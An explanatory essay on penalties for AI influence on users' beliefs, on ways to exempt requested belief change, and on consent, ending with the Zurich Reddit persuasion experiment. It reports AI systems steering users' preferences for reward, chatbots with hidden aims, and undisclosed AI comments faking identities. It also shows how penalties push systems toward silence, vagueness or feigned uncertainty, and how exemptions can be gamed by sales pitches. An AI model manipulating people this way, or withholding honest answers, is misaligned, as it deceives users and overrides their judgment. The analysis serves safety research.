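# Exempting requested belief change from penalties on AI influence

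## Why a penalty on influence falls on honest answers

An influence penalty reduces an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes people's beliefs or preferences. The reward is the number that training pushes the system to increase, such as clicks for a recommender or approving ratings for a chatbot. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because a system that can raise its reward by changing people has an incentive to do so, whether or not they would want it. But a good answer to a question also changes what the person who asked believes, so a penalty on belief change lowers the system's reward for giving one. An obvious fix is a request exemption, which removes or reduces the penalty for belief changes the user asked for.

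In its simplest form, the penalized score is:

score = R − λ × d(beliefs with the system, beliefs under the baseline)

Here R is the ordinary reward, d measures the distance between two sets of beliefs, and the weight λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. The designer measures influence against a baseline course of events, often one in which the system does nothing. The formula needs a baseline because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system. A designer who compared a user's beliefs on Tuesday with those on Monday would penalize the system for the effects of whatever the user read in the newspaper.

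### Why designers want a penalty

The idea became concrete in work on recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed. Simple recommenders pick whatever the user will probably click next. Companies had begun training them instead by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that aims to maximize total reward over a long period. A recommender trained this way can also gain clicks by changing users so that they are easier to please, even if nobody at the company intends it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set out to estimate such shifts before a recommender goes live and to train against them.

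The researchers simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preference pointed in some direction, and items that matched that direction better engaged the user more. Users usually chose the better match from the lists they saw, and their preferences then drifted toward whatever they expected future lists to satisfy. The researchers also made users more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others, so a recommender could gain by steering users' preferences toward the more predictable regions.

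They used two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. The other was what they called natural preference shifts, or how the same users' preferences would have drifted if the recommender had shown them items at random. They measured distance from a baseline by how much less engaging the chosen items would have been to a user with the baseline preferences. The penalized recommender maximized an equally weighted sum of engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

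Without the penalty, reinforcement learning drove users into one corner of preference space. The recommended items scored 7.49 in engagement, but −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57, which raised the sum of the three from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized system was trained on this sum, so its rise is less informative than the roughly 30% drop in engagement. The penalty also helped in a harder test, in which the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past clicks. Judged by the users' true preferences, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

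These are simplified, simulated users in a world that Carroll and colleagues built to reward manipulation. They also conceded that the method will penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

Chatbots have strengthened the motive for penalizing influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that in some conditions had a hidden aim. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, and people whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. Of nine scores from existing tools for spotting manipulative language, only one tracked the size of the shift, and it did so weakly (a correlation of 0.14). That is an argument for penalizing the change in belief rather than the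 wording. Some users also dislike being steered. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position, often because they wanted the decision left to them.

Penalizing the change requires an estimate of it, though, and estimates are still rough. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict each person's final belief from the conversation, the predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real shifts. The model with the highest correlation was off by about 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for assuming every time that nothing had changed.

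### A question about a heat pump

Suppose the estimates were perfect. A user asks a chatbot whether a heat pump would cost less to run than their gas boiler. The chatbot has the relevant facts about the house and the tariffs, and correctly answers yes. The answer is worth 1 unit of reward, and the penalty weight is 3. The baseline is silence, which would leave the user's beliefs unchanged. The answer changes three of those beliefs, each expressed as a probability or degree of agreement between 0 and 1.

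| Belief | Under silence | After the answer | Change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heat pump would be cheaper to run | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| I should replace the boiler this year | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Energy subsidies are good policy | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.95 | 2.85 |

The net score is 1 − 2.85 = −1.85. Silence earns nothing and costs nothing, so it scores 0 and wins.

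A weaker answer still scores worse than silence. An answer worth half as much that moved each belief half as far would score −0.925, and diluting it further in the same proportion would shrink the loss until the chatbot said nothing. So when a system must say something, the penalty favors vagueness. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found that the confidence an AI response expresses can shift how strongly users hold a view, so a penalized system would gain by sounding less sure than its evidence warrants.

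A designer could lower the weight to below about 1.05, where the honest answer breaks even, but the penalty might then fail to deter the influence it is meant to stop. For example, a sales pitch for one particular installer might be worth 2 units to the system and move beliefs by the same total of 0.95. Deterring the pitch takes a weight above 2.1, and at that weight the system would no longer give the honest answer. No single weight deters the pitch while allowing the honest answer, because the formula measures how far beliefs move but not whether they move toward the truth. If the heat pump would in fact cost more to run, a false answer that shifted the user equally far would incur the same penalty of 2.85.

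Limiting the penalty to changes in what people want, and ignoring changes in what they believe, would still penalize honest answers. People want things partly because of what they believe, so a system that informs them will often change what they want. For example, "I should replace the boiler this year" is close to a plain preference, and the change in it alone incurs a penalty of 1.20, which is more than the value of the answer.

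### The general result

The heat-pump numbers are invented, and a skeptic could say they were chosen to make the penalty look bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without depending on any particular weight. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. That model assumes the standard for reward never changes. The paper's version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and a person in a different state may judge the same action differently.

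To say what counts as influence, they imagined a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always does nothing. Under this inaction policy the person still changes, and the probability distribution over the sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that results is the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. They then compared eight objectives that an AI system might pursue, one of which forbids influence outright:

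maximize the expected sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

In words, the system should please the person at each step t, as judged by the person's state at that step, while leaving the course of the person's mind exactly as it would have been. Here s is the situation, a is the AI's action, and H is the number of steps. This requirement is the limit of an influence penalty as its weight goes to infinity.

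In one of their examples, an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates the exposure at −100, but once exposed he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him whenever the interaction runs longer than two steps, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. The constraint is meant to prevent this, and it does, because Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist on his own.

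The constraint also blocks nearly everything else. In four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulated the best policies, the best policy under the constrained objective is to do nothing at every step. In the fifth, a news feed, it is to show ordinary news, which they had treated as the default, instead of clickbait. The equals sign in the constraint allows no changes, even small or welcome ones. In these examples, every action except the default can change the person's state, so the constraint rules out every alternative regardless of its reward.

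These are tiny models with two or three actions each, and a real system often has more ways to help without changing beliefs. An AI that pays a bill on time, for example, can help someone while barely changing what they think. A system that answers questions doesn't have this option because it helps by changing what the person believes, so the result bears directly on the heat-pump case.

This depends on counting beliefs as part of θ. The 2024 paper calls it strange to say that someone has a new reward function merely because they learned a fact. But it also expresses doubt that current methods can separate beliefs from preferences when learning what a person wants, so in practice the two may be lumped together.

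In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want to do now but will be glad of once she has started. The model of her case has exactly the same states, actions, transitions and ratings as the model of Bob's. Most people would be at least tempted to allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only these elements can separate the two cases, so any distinction must rest on something outside the model.

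Carroll and colleagues thought some influence should be allowed. They remarked that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They proposed permitting any policy that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. This rule allows some influence, but inaction always qualifies too, and it may be the only policy that qualifies when those versions disagree sharply.

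Later work has tried to loosen the constraint. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, called it implausible to try to prevent all influence on preferences. They suggested a budget that lets preferences move away from the baseline, up to a cap per step and a cap in total. They also let the baseline vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with silence. Tests of chatbots already use baselines of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people steered by a model with people in a non-AI condition who used flip cards. If the baseline for the heat-pump question were a competent heating engineer who gave the same answer, the distance and the penalty would both be zero.

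That would be a real improvement, but the designer would then have to know what a competent engineer would have said and find an equivalent for every other question a user might ask. For beliefs, Kanwal and Tran used a separate rule under which the system must not increase a person's expected factual error. A correct answer about running costs easily satisfies this rule. The rule does not cover whether energy subsidies are good policy, because Kanwal and Tran restricted it to matters of fact. It is also not entirely clear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot that has just received a question, since a refusal is also a kind of reply and the user may well infer something from it.

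The request exemption instead keeps the penalty and the do-nothing baseline and adds a fact that the models above leave out, which is whether the user asked. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, but the user with the boiler did ask about running costs, so on the simplest version of the proposal the system should incur no penalty for telling them.

It is less clear why asking should make this difference. One possible reason is consent, since by asking, the user agreed to have that belief changed. The other is user-directed inquiry, in which the user chooses the questions, can challenge the answers and can stop, so the resulting belief is largely their own work. Either can occur without the other. Someone may consent to an hour-long lecture designed to convert them but have no control over how it goes. A user who steers an entire conversation may also end up with a change in a belief they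 never agreed to have changed.

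## Ways to write the exemption

Whichever of these reasons is right, a designer still has to write the exemption into the formula. Researchers faced a similar problem in earlier work on low-impact AI, where the penalty covers any large change to the world, not only changes to people's minds, and the designer has to exempt the effect the system is meant to produce.

### Permitted effects in low-impact AI

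Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a penalty of the same form, comparing the actual world with one in which the system had never been turned on. They suggested tracking millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. But a cure for cancer would also disturb many of these quantities, so they looked for ways to permit an effect that people want.

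The obvious way is to lower the penalty weight until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the system did nothing, and the next reduction might make the system dangerous without first making it useful. There might be no safe setting, because the mere news that the system had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI.

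They also considered leaving the system's message out of the penalty. The penalty then compares a world where the system sent a given message with one where a random generator happened to produce the same message. The message's effects occur in both worlds and cancel out, so the penalty falls only on influence by other routes, such as taking over other computers. They pointed out that this confines the danger to the message but doesn't make the message safe.

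Another method has a substitute, such as a human or a simple chatbot, send a message if the system stays off. A coherent message then no longer shows that the system is on. But the system can now minimize its impact by imitating the substitute perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the substitute. To avoid this, Armstrong and Levinstein held fixed a later announcement of success. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random draw picks one if the system is off. Someone later announces that the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares worlds in which the system picked the winner with worlds in which the random draw did. The winnings appear in both, so the system can make them far more likely without incurring a penalty for them.

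Their most elaborate method uses two AI systems to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One calculates the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each measures its own impact on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser would lack a coordinate and miss, so each output counts as low-impact, even though the two together deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the systems can observe that both are on, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that reads the whole conversation.

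Commenters had already seen that answers would pose a special difficulty. One commenter on an earlier forum post by Armstrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, imagined a system that answers "yes" to a mathematical question. The reader sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To restore the baseline, the system breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself. Another commenter had suggested counting only effects outside a sealed box over the next hour, after which people would look inside. That removes the motive to destroy Florida, but only because the penalty no longer covers what the answer does once people have read it, which is both the largest and the intended effect of a system that answers questions.

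Writing the exemption seems to require some knowledge of what people want. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and neutral about human values. The system can get this knowledge by asking. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a method in which the system first looks for a plan that needs no further permission. If there is none, it asks a person which features of the world it may alter and plans again. If it still can't avoid side effects, it stops. A request exemption instead relies on the user to volunteer this permission by asking a question.

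No published influence penalty seems to contain a clause about requests, so the five clauses below combine parts that researchers have published separately. The closest existing rule is in the benchmark *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which includes questions that language models wrote as imaginary users with odd values, such as someone who will buy only hexagonal furniture. The rubric starts an assistant with 10 points and deducts 3 for using subtle tactics to steer the user away from the value, such as "unsolicited counterarguments". The deduction therefore depends partly on whether the user asked. But the rubric grades the text of a reply in a test, whereas an influence penalty measures, during training, how a person's beliefs and actions change.

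### Exempting the whole reply

In the heat-pump example, the honest answer earns an ordinary reward R of 1, the penalty weight λ is 3, and the answer moves three beliefs by 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05. Write Δᵢ for the change in belief i compared with silence. The broadest clause switches the penalty off whenever the user has asked for something:

score = R − λ × (1 − A) × Σ|Δᵢ|

Here A is 1 if the user made a request and 0 otherwise. The honest answer now scores 1 and silence scores 0, so the system answers. The system only has to detect that the user made a request, not what it was about.

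That is also the clause's weakness, which it shares with Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for messages. Once the user asks about running costs, the reply can change any belief without penalty. Suppose the chatbot ignores the question and gives the sales pitch for one installer, which was worth 2 units to the system, and the pitch shifts only beliefs about the installer, by 0.95. With no penalty for that shift, the pitch scores 2, which is more than the honest answer scores.

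### Exempting only the belief asked about

A narrower clause keeps the penalty on everything except the subject of the question:

score = R − λ × Σ|Δᵢ|, summed over the beliefs the user did not ask about

The belief about running costs no longer counts towards the penalty. Wanting to replace the boiler still adds 1.20 and the view on subsidies adds 0.15, so the honest answer scores −0.35. The pitch scores −0.85, and silence scores higher than both. The clause fails because people usually ask questions in order to decide something. Someone who learns that a heat pump would be cheaper to run will often become keener to buy one, and the system incurs a penalty for that change.

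The system must now detect the content of the request as well. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) makes a similar distinction, defining an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the system's objective does not explicitly specify. The paper does not try to define explicit specification formally, and it notes that beliefs are largely unobservable. A user's question specifies the permitted change only loosely. For example, "Would it cost less to run?" could refer to this winter or to the next fifteen years.

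One of their examples shows another drawback of a narrow clause. A man believes that the mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. In fact, it is open and there is a pandemic. A virtual assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and catches the disease. If he had asked about opening hours, this clause would let the assistant tell him the hours without penalty but penalize it for warning him about the pandemic.

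### Exempting what follows from the answer

The next clause also exempts the conclusions that the user's own views support:

score = R − λ × Σ|Δᵢ − Fᵢ|

Fᵢ is the change in belief i that would follow from accepting the answer, given what the user already believes and wants. For the belief the user asked about, Fᵢ is the whole change. Suppose the user wants lower bills and can afford the work, so the news about running costs would by itself add 0.40 to their agreement with replacing the boiler. Then the only penalty left is the 0.15 for subsidies, and the honest answer scores 0.85.

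This version also limits how far the system can shift the user's beliefs. If the chatbot raised the user's belief about replacing the boiler to 0.90 instead of 0.60, the extra 0.30 would add a penalty of 0.90 and bring the score down to −0.05. The pitch still scores −0.85, because the running costs of heat pumps in general don't imply anything about one installer.

This requires the system to model how the particular user reasons. Cheaper running costs give a tenant who is moving out next month no reason to replace the boiler, so the same shift of 0.40 would incur the full penalty of 1.20. People also fail to draw conclusions that their views support, so the designer has to decide whether Fᵢ means what the user would infer or what they ought to infer. A generous estimate could exempt almost any shift. For example, if cheap running costs counted as evidence that subsidies work, the last 0.05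 would be exempt too.

The clause also does not check whether the answer is true, so a false answer would score 0.85 too if the user believed it and rewarded it equally. The warning about the pandemic would still be penalized, because the danger does not follow from the opening hours.

### Discounting the penalty

A designer who thinks a full exemption too generous could keep a share k of the penalty when the user asks:

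score = R − k × λ × Σ|Δᵢ|

A reply that moved only the belief about running costs would normally incur a penalty of 1.50, so it is worth giving if less than two thirds of that penalty remains. The full honest answer is worth giving only if k is below about 0.35, but the installer's pitch is worth making whenever k is below about 0.70. Like a lower weight, the discount therefore has no setting that allows the honest answer while deterring the pitch.

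The share k can also represent doubt about whether the user asked. If a classifier estimates an 80% chance that the user did, the designer could keep 20% of the penalty, and the honest answer would score 0.43. At 60%, the answer would score −0.14, and the system would stay silent.

### Replacing silence as the baseline

The last clause keeps the whole penalty but measures it from a different starting point when the user asks a question:

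score = R − λ × d(beliefs after the reply, beliefs after a plain reference answer)

If the reference answer matches the honest one, as with the heating engineer, the honest answer scores 1. Silence now scores −2.85, because it leaves the user's beliefs unchanged when a plain answer would have changed them. No other clause penalizes a failure to answer.

The system has to detect the question, and the designer needs a good answer from another source. This reference answer is another form of Armstrong and Levinstein's substitute speaker, and it brings back the incentive to imitate. Suppose the reference answer wrongly said that a heat pump would cost more, and would have lowered the user's belief from 0.30 to 0.10. The correct answer, which raises the belief to 0.80, would incur a penalty of 2.10 on that belief alone, compared with 0.60 for silence. Holding fixed a later success, as in the stock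 example, might help with a question about running costs, since the user will eventually see the bills, but it would not help with whether subsidies are good policy.

The designer must also predict how the user would react to the reference answer. If the designer overestimates how easily that answer would convince a skeptical user, the system gains by pressing the user until they agree.

The table gives the scores under each clause when the user has asked about running costs. The discount leaves one third of the penalty in place.

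| Clause | Honest answer | Installer pitch | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the whole reply | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Exempt only the belief asked about | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Also exempt what follows from the answer | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Discount the penalty | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Use a reference answer as the baseline | 1 | −3.70 | −2.85 |

The pitch does so badly against the reference answer because it changes beliefs that a plain answer would have left alone and fails to change the ones a plain answer would have changed. Only this baseline and the exemption for what follows rank the honest answer first, but they also require the designer to know the most.

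### Recognizing a request

Every clause depends on telling when the user has asked for something, and question marks don't reliably show this. "Who in their right mind would buy a heat pump?" is usually a statement of opinion. If the system treats it as a request, the broadest clause exempts any argument in the reply. "My gas bill has doubled and I can't work out why" contains no question, but most people would hear it as a request for help.

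*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI systems that offer help unprompted. It defines a system as acting on its own initiative only if the system introduces something, such as a new goal or a new time to act, that doesn't follow from the current request or a rule the user set earlier. Choosing how to word content the user already requested does not count. By this test, the chatbot acts on its own initiative when it brings up subsidies but not when it chooses how to phrase the cost comparison, although the phrasing can also influence what the user believes.

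Tang and colleagues also keep permission separate from guesses about what the user would like. A ledger records what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter it, so accepting one suggestion does not authorize more. In the heat pump example, this would stop the system from assuming that a user who kept reading about subsidies had asked about them. But a ledger this strict suits payments better than conversation, and it might well miss the complaint about the gas bill.

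Vague questions are harder because the request is real but its content is unclear. "What should I do about my heating?" could concern cost, comfort or emissions. If the system reads the question narrowly, the exemption covers too little for a useful answer, and if it reads it broadly, the exemption might cover energy policy. The system could ask what the user means. Sturgeon and colleagues test whether assistants do this when a question lacks crucial information, such as one asking where to eat in a new city without naming the city. An assistant loses all 10 points if it asks nothing and 4 if it asks about the wrong thing. They concede that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. A clarifying question can also steer the user toward a request that suits the system.

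A standing instruction is a single request that applies to many later messages. Tang and colleagues do not count a timer as the system's initiative, even though the system speaks first, because the user's rule sets the time in advance. But "Keep me informed about heat pumps" lets the system decide what counts as news and when to send it. If the instruction counts as a request each time, the broadest clause exempts every message. Ten messages that each raised the user's support for subsidies by 0.05 would take it from 0.40 to 0.90 without penalty. If the designer read the instruction as covering products and prices but not policy, the exemption for what follows would leave a total penalty of 1.50.

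Software permissions have the same weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a tool called Janus that turns a user's decision about one case into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. A ledger entry would at least limit the instruction to a topic, a purpose and a period, for example heat-pump prices, to help the user decide whether to buy, until the end of winter. Without an expiry date, the exemption would continue long after the user had bought a heat pump and stopped caring about prices.

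### Ranking truth above low impact

A designer might try to avoid these problems by ranking truthfulness above low impact instead of writing an exemption. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such a ranking for assistants that people can correct and shut down. The assistant has five separate scores, in descending order of weight: deference to humans, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary usefulness. Nayebi spaces the weights so that gains in low impact or usefulness cannot outweigh the loss from a lie. The truthfulness score is +1 if every sentence the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.

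This deals with the false answer about running costs, which most of the five clauses let through, but it does not make the assistant give the true one. Silence contains no false sentence, so it also scores +1 under Nayebi's formula. The choice between silence and the true answer then depends on low impact, which ranks above usefulness. If low impact included changes in the user's beliefs, the assistant would again choose silence. Even exempting what follows from the answer might not prevent this, because the remaining shift of 0.05 on subsidies could outweigh the answer's usefulness.

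Nayebi's low-impact score measures how far an action changes the assistant's own expectations about a set of side goals, such as whether the off switch still works. It does not measure the user's beliefs, so a true answer that changed only the user's mind would incur no penalty unless the designer added a side goal that depended on those beliefs. Under the ranking, honest answers therefore go unpenalized, but so does the installer's pitch if every sentence in it is true. A designer could also change the truthfulness score so that silence scored lower than a true answer whenever the user had asked a question, but the system would then have to recognize requests after all.

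## Consent as a ground for the exemption

Recognizing requests matters only if a request changes what a system may do to someone's beliefs. One reason to think it does comes from medicine, where a patient's consent makes the difference between surgery and assault. Applied to answers, the argument has four steps:

1. Influencing someone can wrong them by bypassing their say over their own mind.
2. A person can waive that complaint by consenting to the influence.
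3. Asking a question is a way of consenting to the change in belief that an answer brings.
4. So answering the question does not wrong the person in this way.

The argument from consent is only about wrongs to the user. The user's consent does not by itself remove the system's incentive to change people to gain reward.

### Why being asked matters

The first step is too strong if it means that every unrequested change in belief wrongs someone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats rational persuasion, such as encouraging a user to exercise by describing the benefits for the heart, as generally unproblematic because it respects the user's ability to reason. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) holds that influence is acceptable unless some property makes it wrong, such as secrecy, harm or a lack of consent. On either view, an honest comparison of heating costs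 might need no consent, in which case it would hardly matter whether the user had asked for it.

Philosophical work on epistemic paternalism gives a reason consent might matter. Paternalism limits people's choices without their consent for their own good, and epistemic paternalism does this to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman opened the topic in 1991 with the case of a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury (recounted in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers*). In 2013 Ahlstrom-Vij defended a wider class of interventions, which interfere with a person's inquiry for that person's epistemic good without consulting them. An intervention that the person was consulted about is not epistemic paternalism under this definition.

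In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson argues that interference is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it. Jackson prefers this test to one based on consultation because someone might consult you, hear you refuse and interfere anyway. Jackson also notes that interference ranges from a talkative neighbor sharing facts nobody asked about to brainwashing and threats. A student who finds a philosophy book in the library and reads it may change their mind completely, but the book's author has not treated them paternalistically, because the student chose to read it. A user who asks about heat pumps has made a similar choice.

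Even good reasons can be unwelcome when nobody asked for them. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to find or weigh them. If a user asks how to bleed a radiator and the chatbot lectures them on replacing the boiler, it may imply that they hadn't thought about their own heating. The same points are much less likely to insult a user who asked for them.

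Unrequested persuasion isn't always disrespectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents. Ahlstrom-Vij also thinks epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified, and the virtual assistant's unrequested warning about the pandemic at the mall seems easy to justify. So a request can remove a complaint the user would otherwise have had, but a user who made no request doesn't necessarily have one.

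The literature on paternalism also counts against silence. Goldman's judge interferes by withholding evidence, and a chatbot does something similar when it refuses to compare running costs because the answer might change the user's mind. The designer's motive differs, since the penalty protects the user from influence rather than error. But the designer has still decided for the user that their beliefs should stay as they are, even though the user has just asked for help revising one.

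### Whether a question amounts to consent

Bioethicists have worked out the theory of consent in most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another's action "under a certain description". A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer exam has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Either party can propose the action, so a question can count as consent even though the asker speaks first. A question is also more explicit than some consent that medicine accepts, as when a patient sees the needle and silently holds out an arm.

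A request authorizes only the kind of influence it describes. Someone who asks "Would a heat pump cost less to run?" has agreed to a comparison of running costs but not to a sales pitch. The asker has also waived only some complaints about the answer. Besides influence without consent, Bezou-Vrakatseli and her coauthors list influence that causes harm, exploits private information or serves someone else's interests. A requested answer could still be objectionable for any of these reasons.

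Consent is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily, is competent to give it and has adequate information. Bioethicists usually also want it to be specific and revocable. The heat-pump question meets most of these conditions fairly easily.

The user's consent is voluntary, because nobody threatened them into asking. Some philosophers doubt that people choose freely when they have no decent alternative, which might apply to a user who can't afford an energy adviser. One reply is that an offer undermines consent only if it takes options away, and a chatbot that offers to answer adds one. Hidden steering is a greater threat to consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which discusses social robots, argues that if a technology steers someone towards a decision, the decision is not truly theirs, and no amount of information can make it consent. If a chatbot had planted the question about heat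 pumps, the user's asking it would be weak evidence of consent.

Competence is harder to check. Most adults can decide whether they want to hear about heating costs, but a chatbot often can't tell whether it is talking to an adult.

How much a person must know in order to consent is disputed in medicine too. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. Patients need to know the main risks but not the history of the disease. By analogy, the user with the boiler doesn't need to know how a language model works, but a reasonable user would want to know that the answer comes from an AI system and that an installer is paying for it, if one is. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the people whose chatbot had a hidden aim lacked this kind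 of information, so their willingness to talk was not informed consent to what the chatbot was doing.

A question is usually more specific than the forms people sign before treatment. A patient who asks about treatments but not survival odds has authorized an answer only about treatments, and Jackson mentions patients who choose not to know about their own medical condition. A standing instruction such as "Tell me whatever I ought to know" is closer to what bioethicists call *carte blanche*, or general consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate. They usually discourage it, but since 2018 US federal rules have let people who donate blood in a trial authorize its use in future trials without consenting to each one.

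The last condition, revocability, requires that the user be able to stop, and a user can normally close the chat.

The conditions can be stricter for some questions than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for consent rises with the risk and impact of an intervention, with how controversial the values involved are, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. A nurse with a long line of patients doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a needle prick to each of them. By this standard, a casual question is enough for an answer about running costs, but an argument about energy subsidies would need a clearer invitation, especially if the chatbot's owner has a stake in the policy.

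### An experiment on people who had invited persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who had asked for persuasion but had not agreed to the kind they received. They ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta" symbol to replies that change their view.

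The researchers randomly assigned posts to three conditions, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the style of the forum. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, a judge model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner without disclosing that AI had written it.

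The personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for direct replies by people. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted. The Decoder reported 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas in all, about one delta for every 13 comments. Deltas also record only what posters chose to acknowledge at the time, not whether any change in belief lasted. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, faulted the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system.

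The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defense that on this forum "people ask for arguments against views they hold". The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without asking, and pointed out that the forum had taken part in other studies. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

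The university first replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, although it had already formally warned the principal investigator. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and that the university would review such studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they also permanently stopped using the data.

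The researchers were right that the posters had asked others to challenge their beliefs. The posters did so voluntarily, named the exact belief, and could stop reading the replies. But they had invited replies under rules that prohibited AI-generated comments, and they could not withdraw from the experiment because nobody told them they were in it.

One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report argued that the source shouldn't matter, because the words produce the effect. That is much more plausible for an argument that anyone can check, such as one about the effect of unequal pay on teachers, than for testimony. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a reader who gave weight to such a claim was relying on an invented experience. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI comments and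 found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity.

The university's point about minimal risk has some support, since US federal rules waive some consent requirements for studies that pose no more than minimal risk. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes withholding information from outright lies, which it says remain forbidden even where disclosure is unnecessary. Withholding information can be compatible with consent to a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), every participant had agreed to take part in the research, though the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

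A request exemption could easily repeat the Zurich researchers' mistake. The clause that exempts the whole reply would remove the penalty because the posters asked to have their views changed. The clauses that exempt the belief asked about would also exempt the change in the posted opinion, however the AI produced it. If consent is the reason for the exemption, detecting a request is not enough. The exemption should also require that the user know they are talking to an AI system and what its aim is, and that the system not invent a life story for itself.

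The size of the change in belief would not reveal the problem either. Personalized replies used inferences about ethnicity and politics that posters had not agreed to, but they were barely more persuasive than generic ones, and the margins of error overlapped. A penalty proportional to the change would therefore be almost the same for both.

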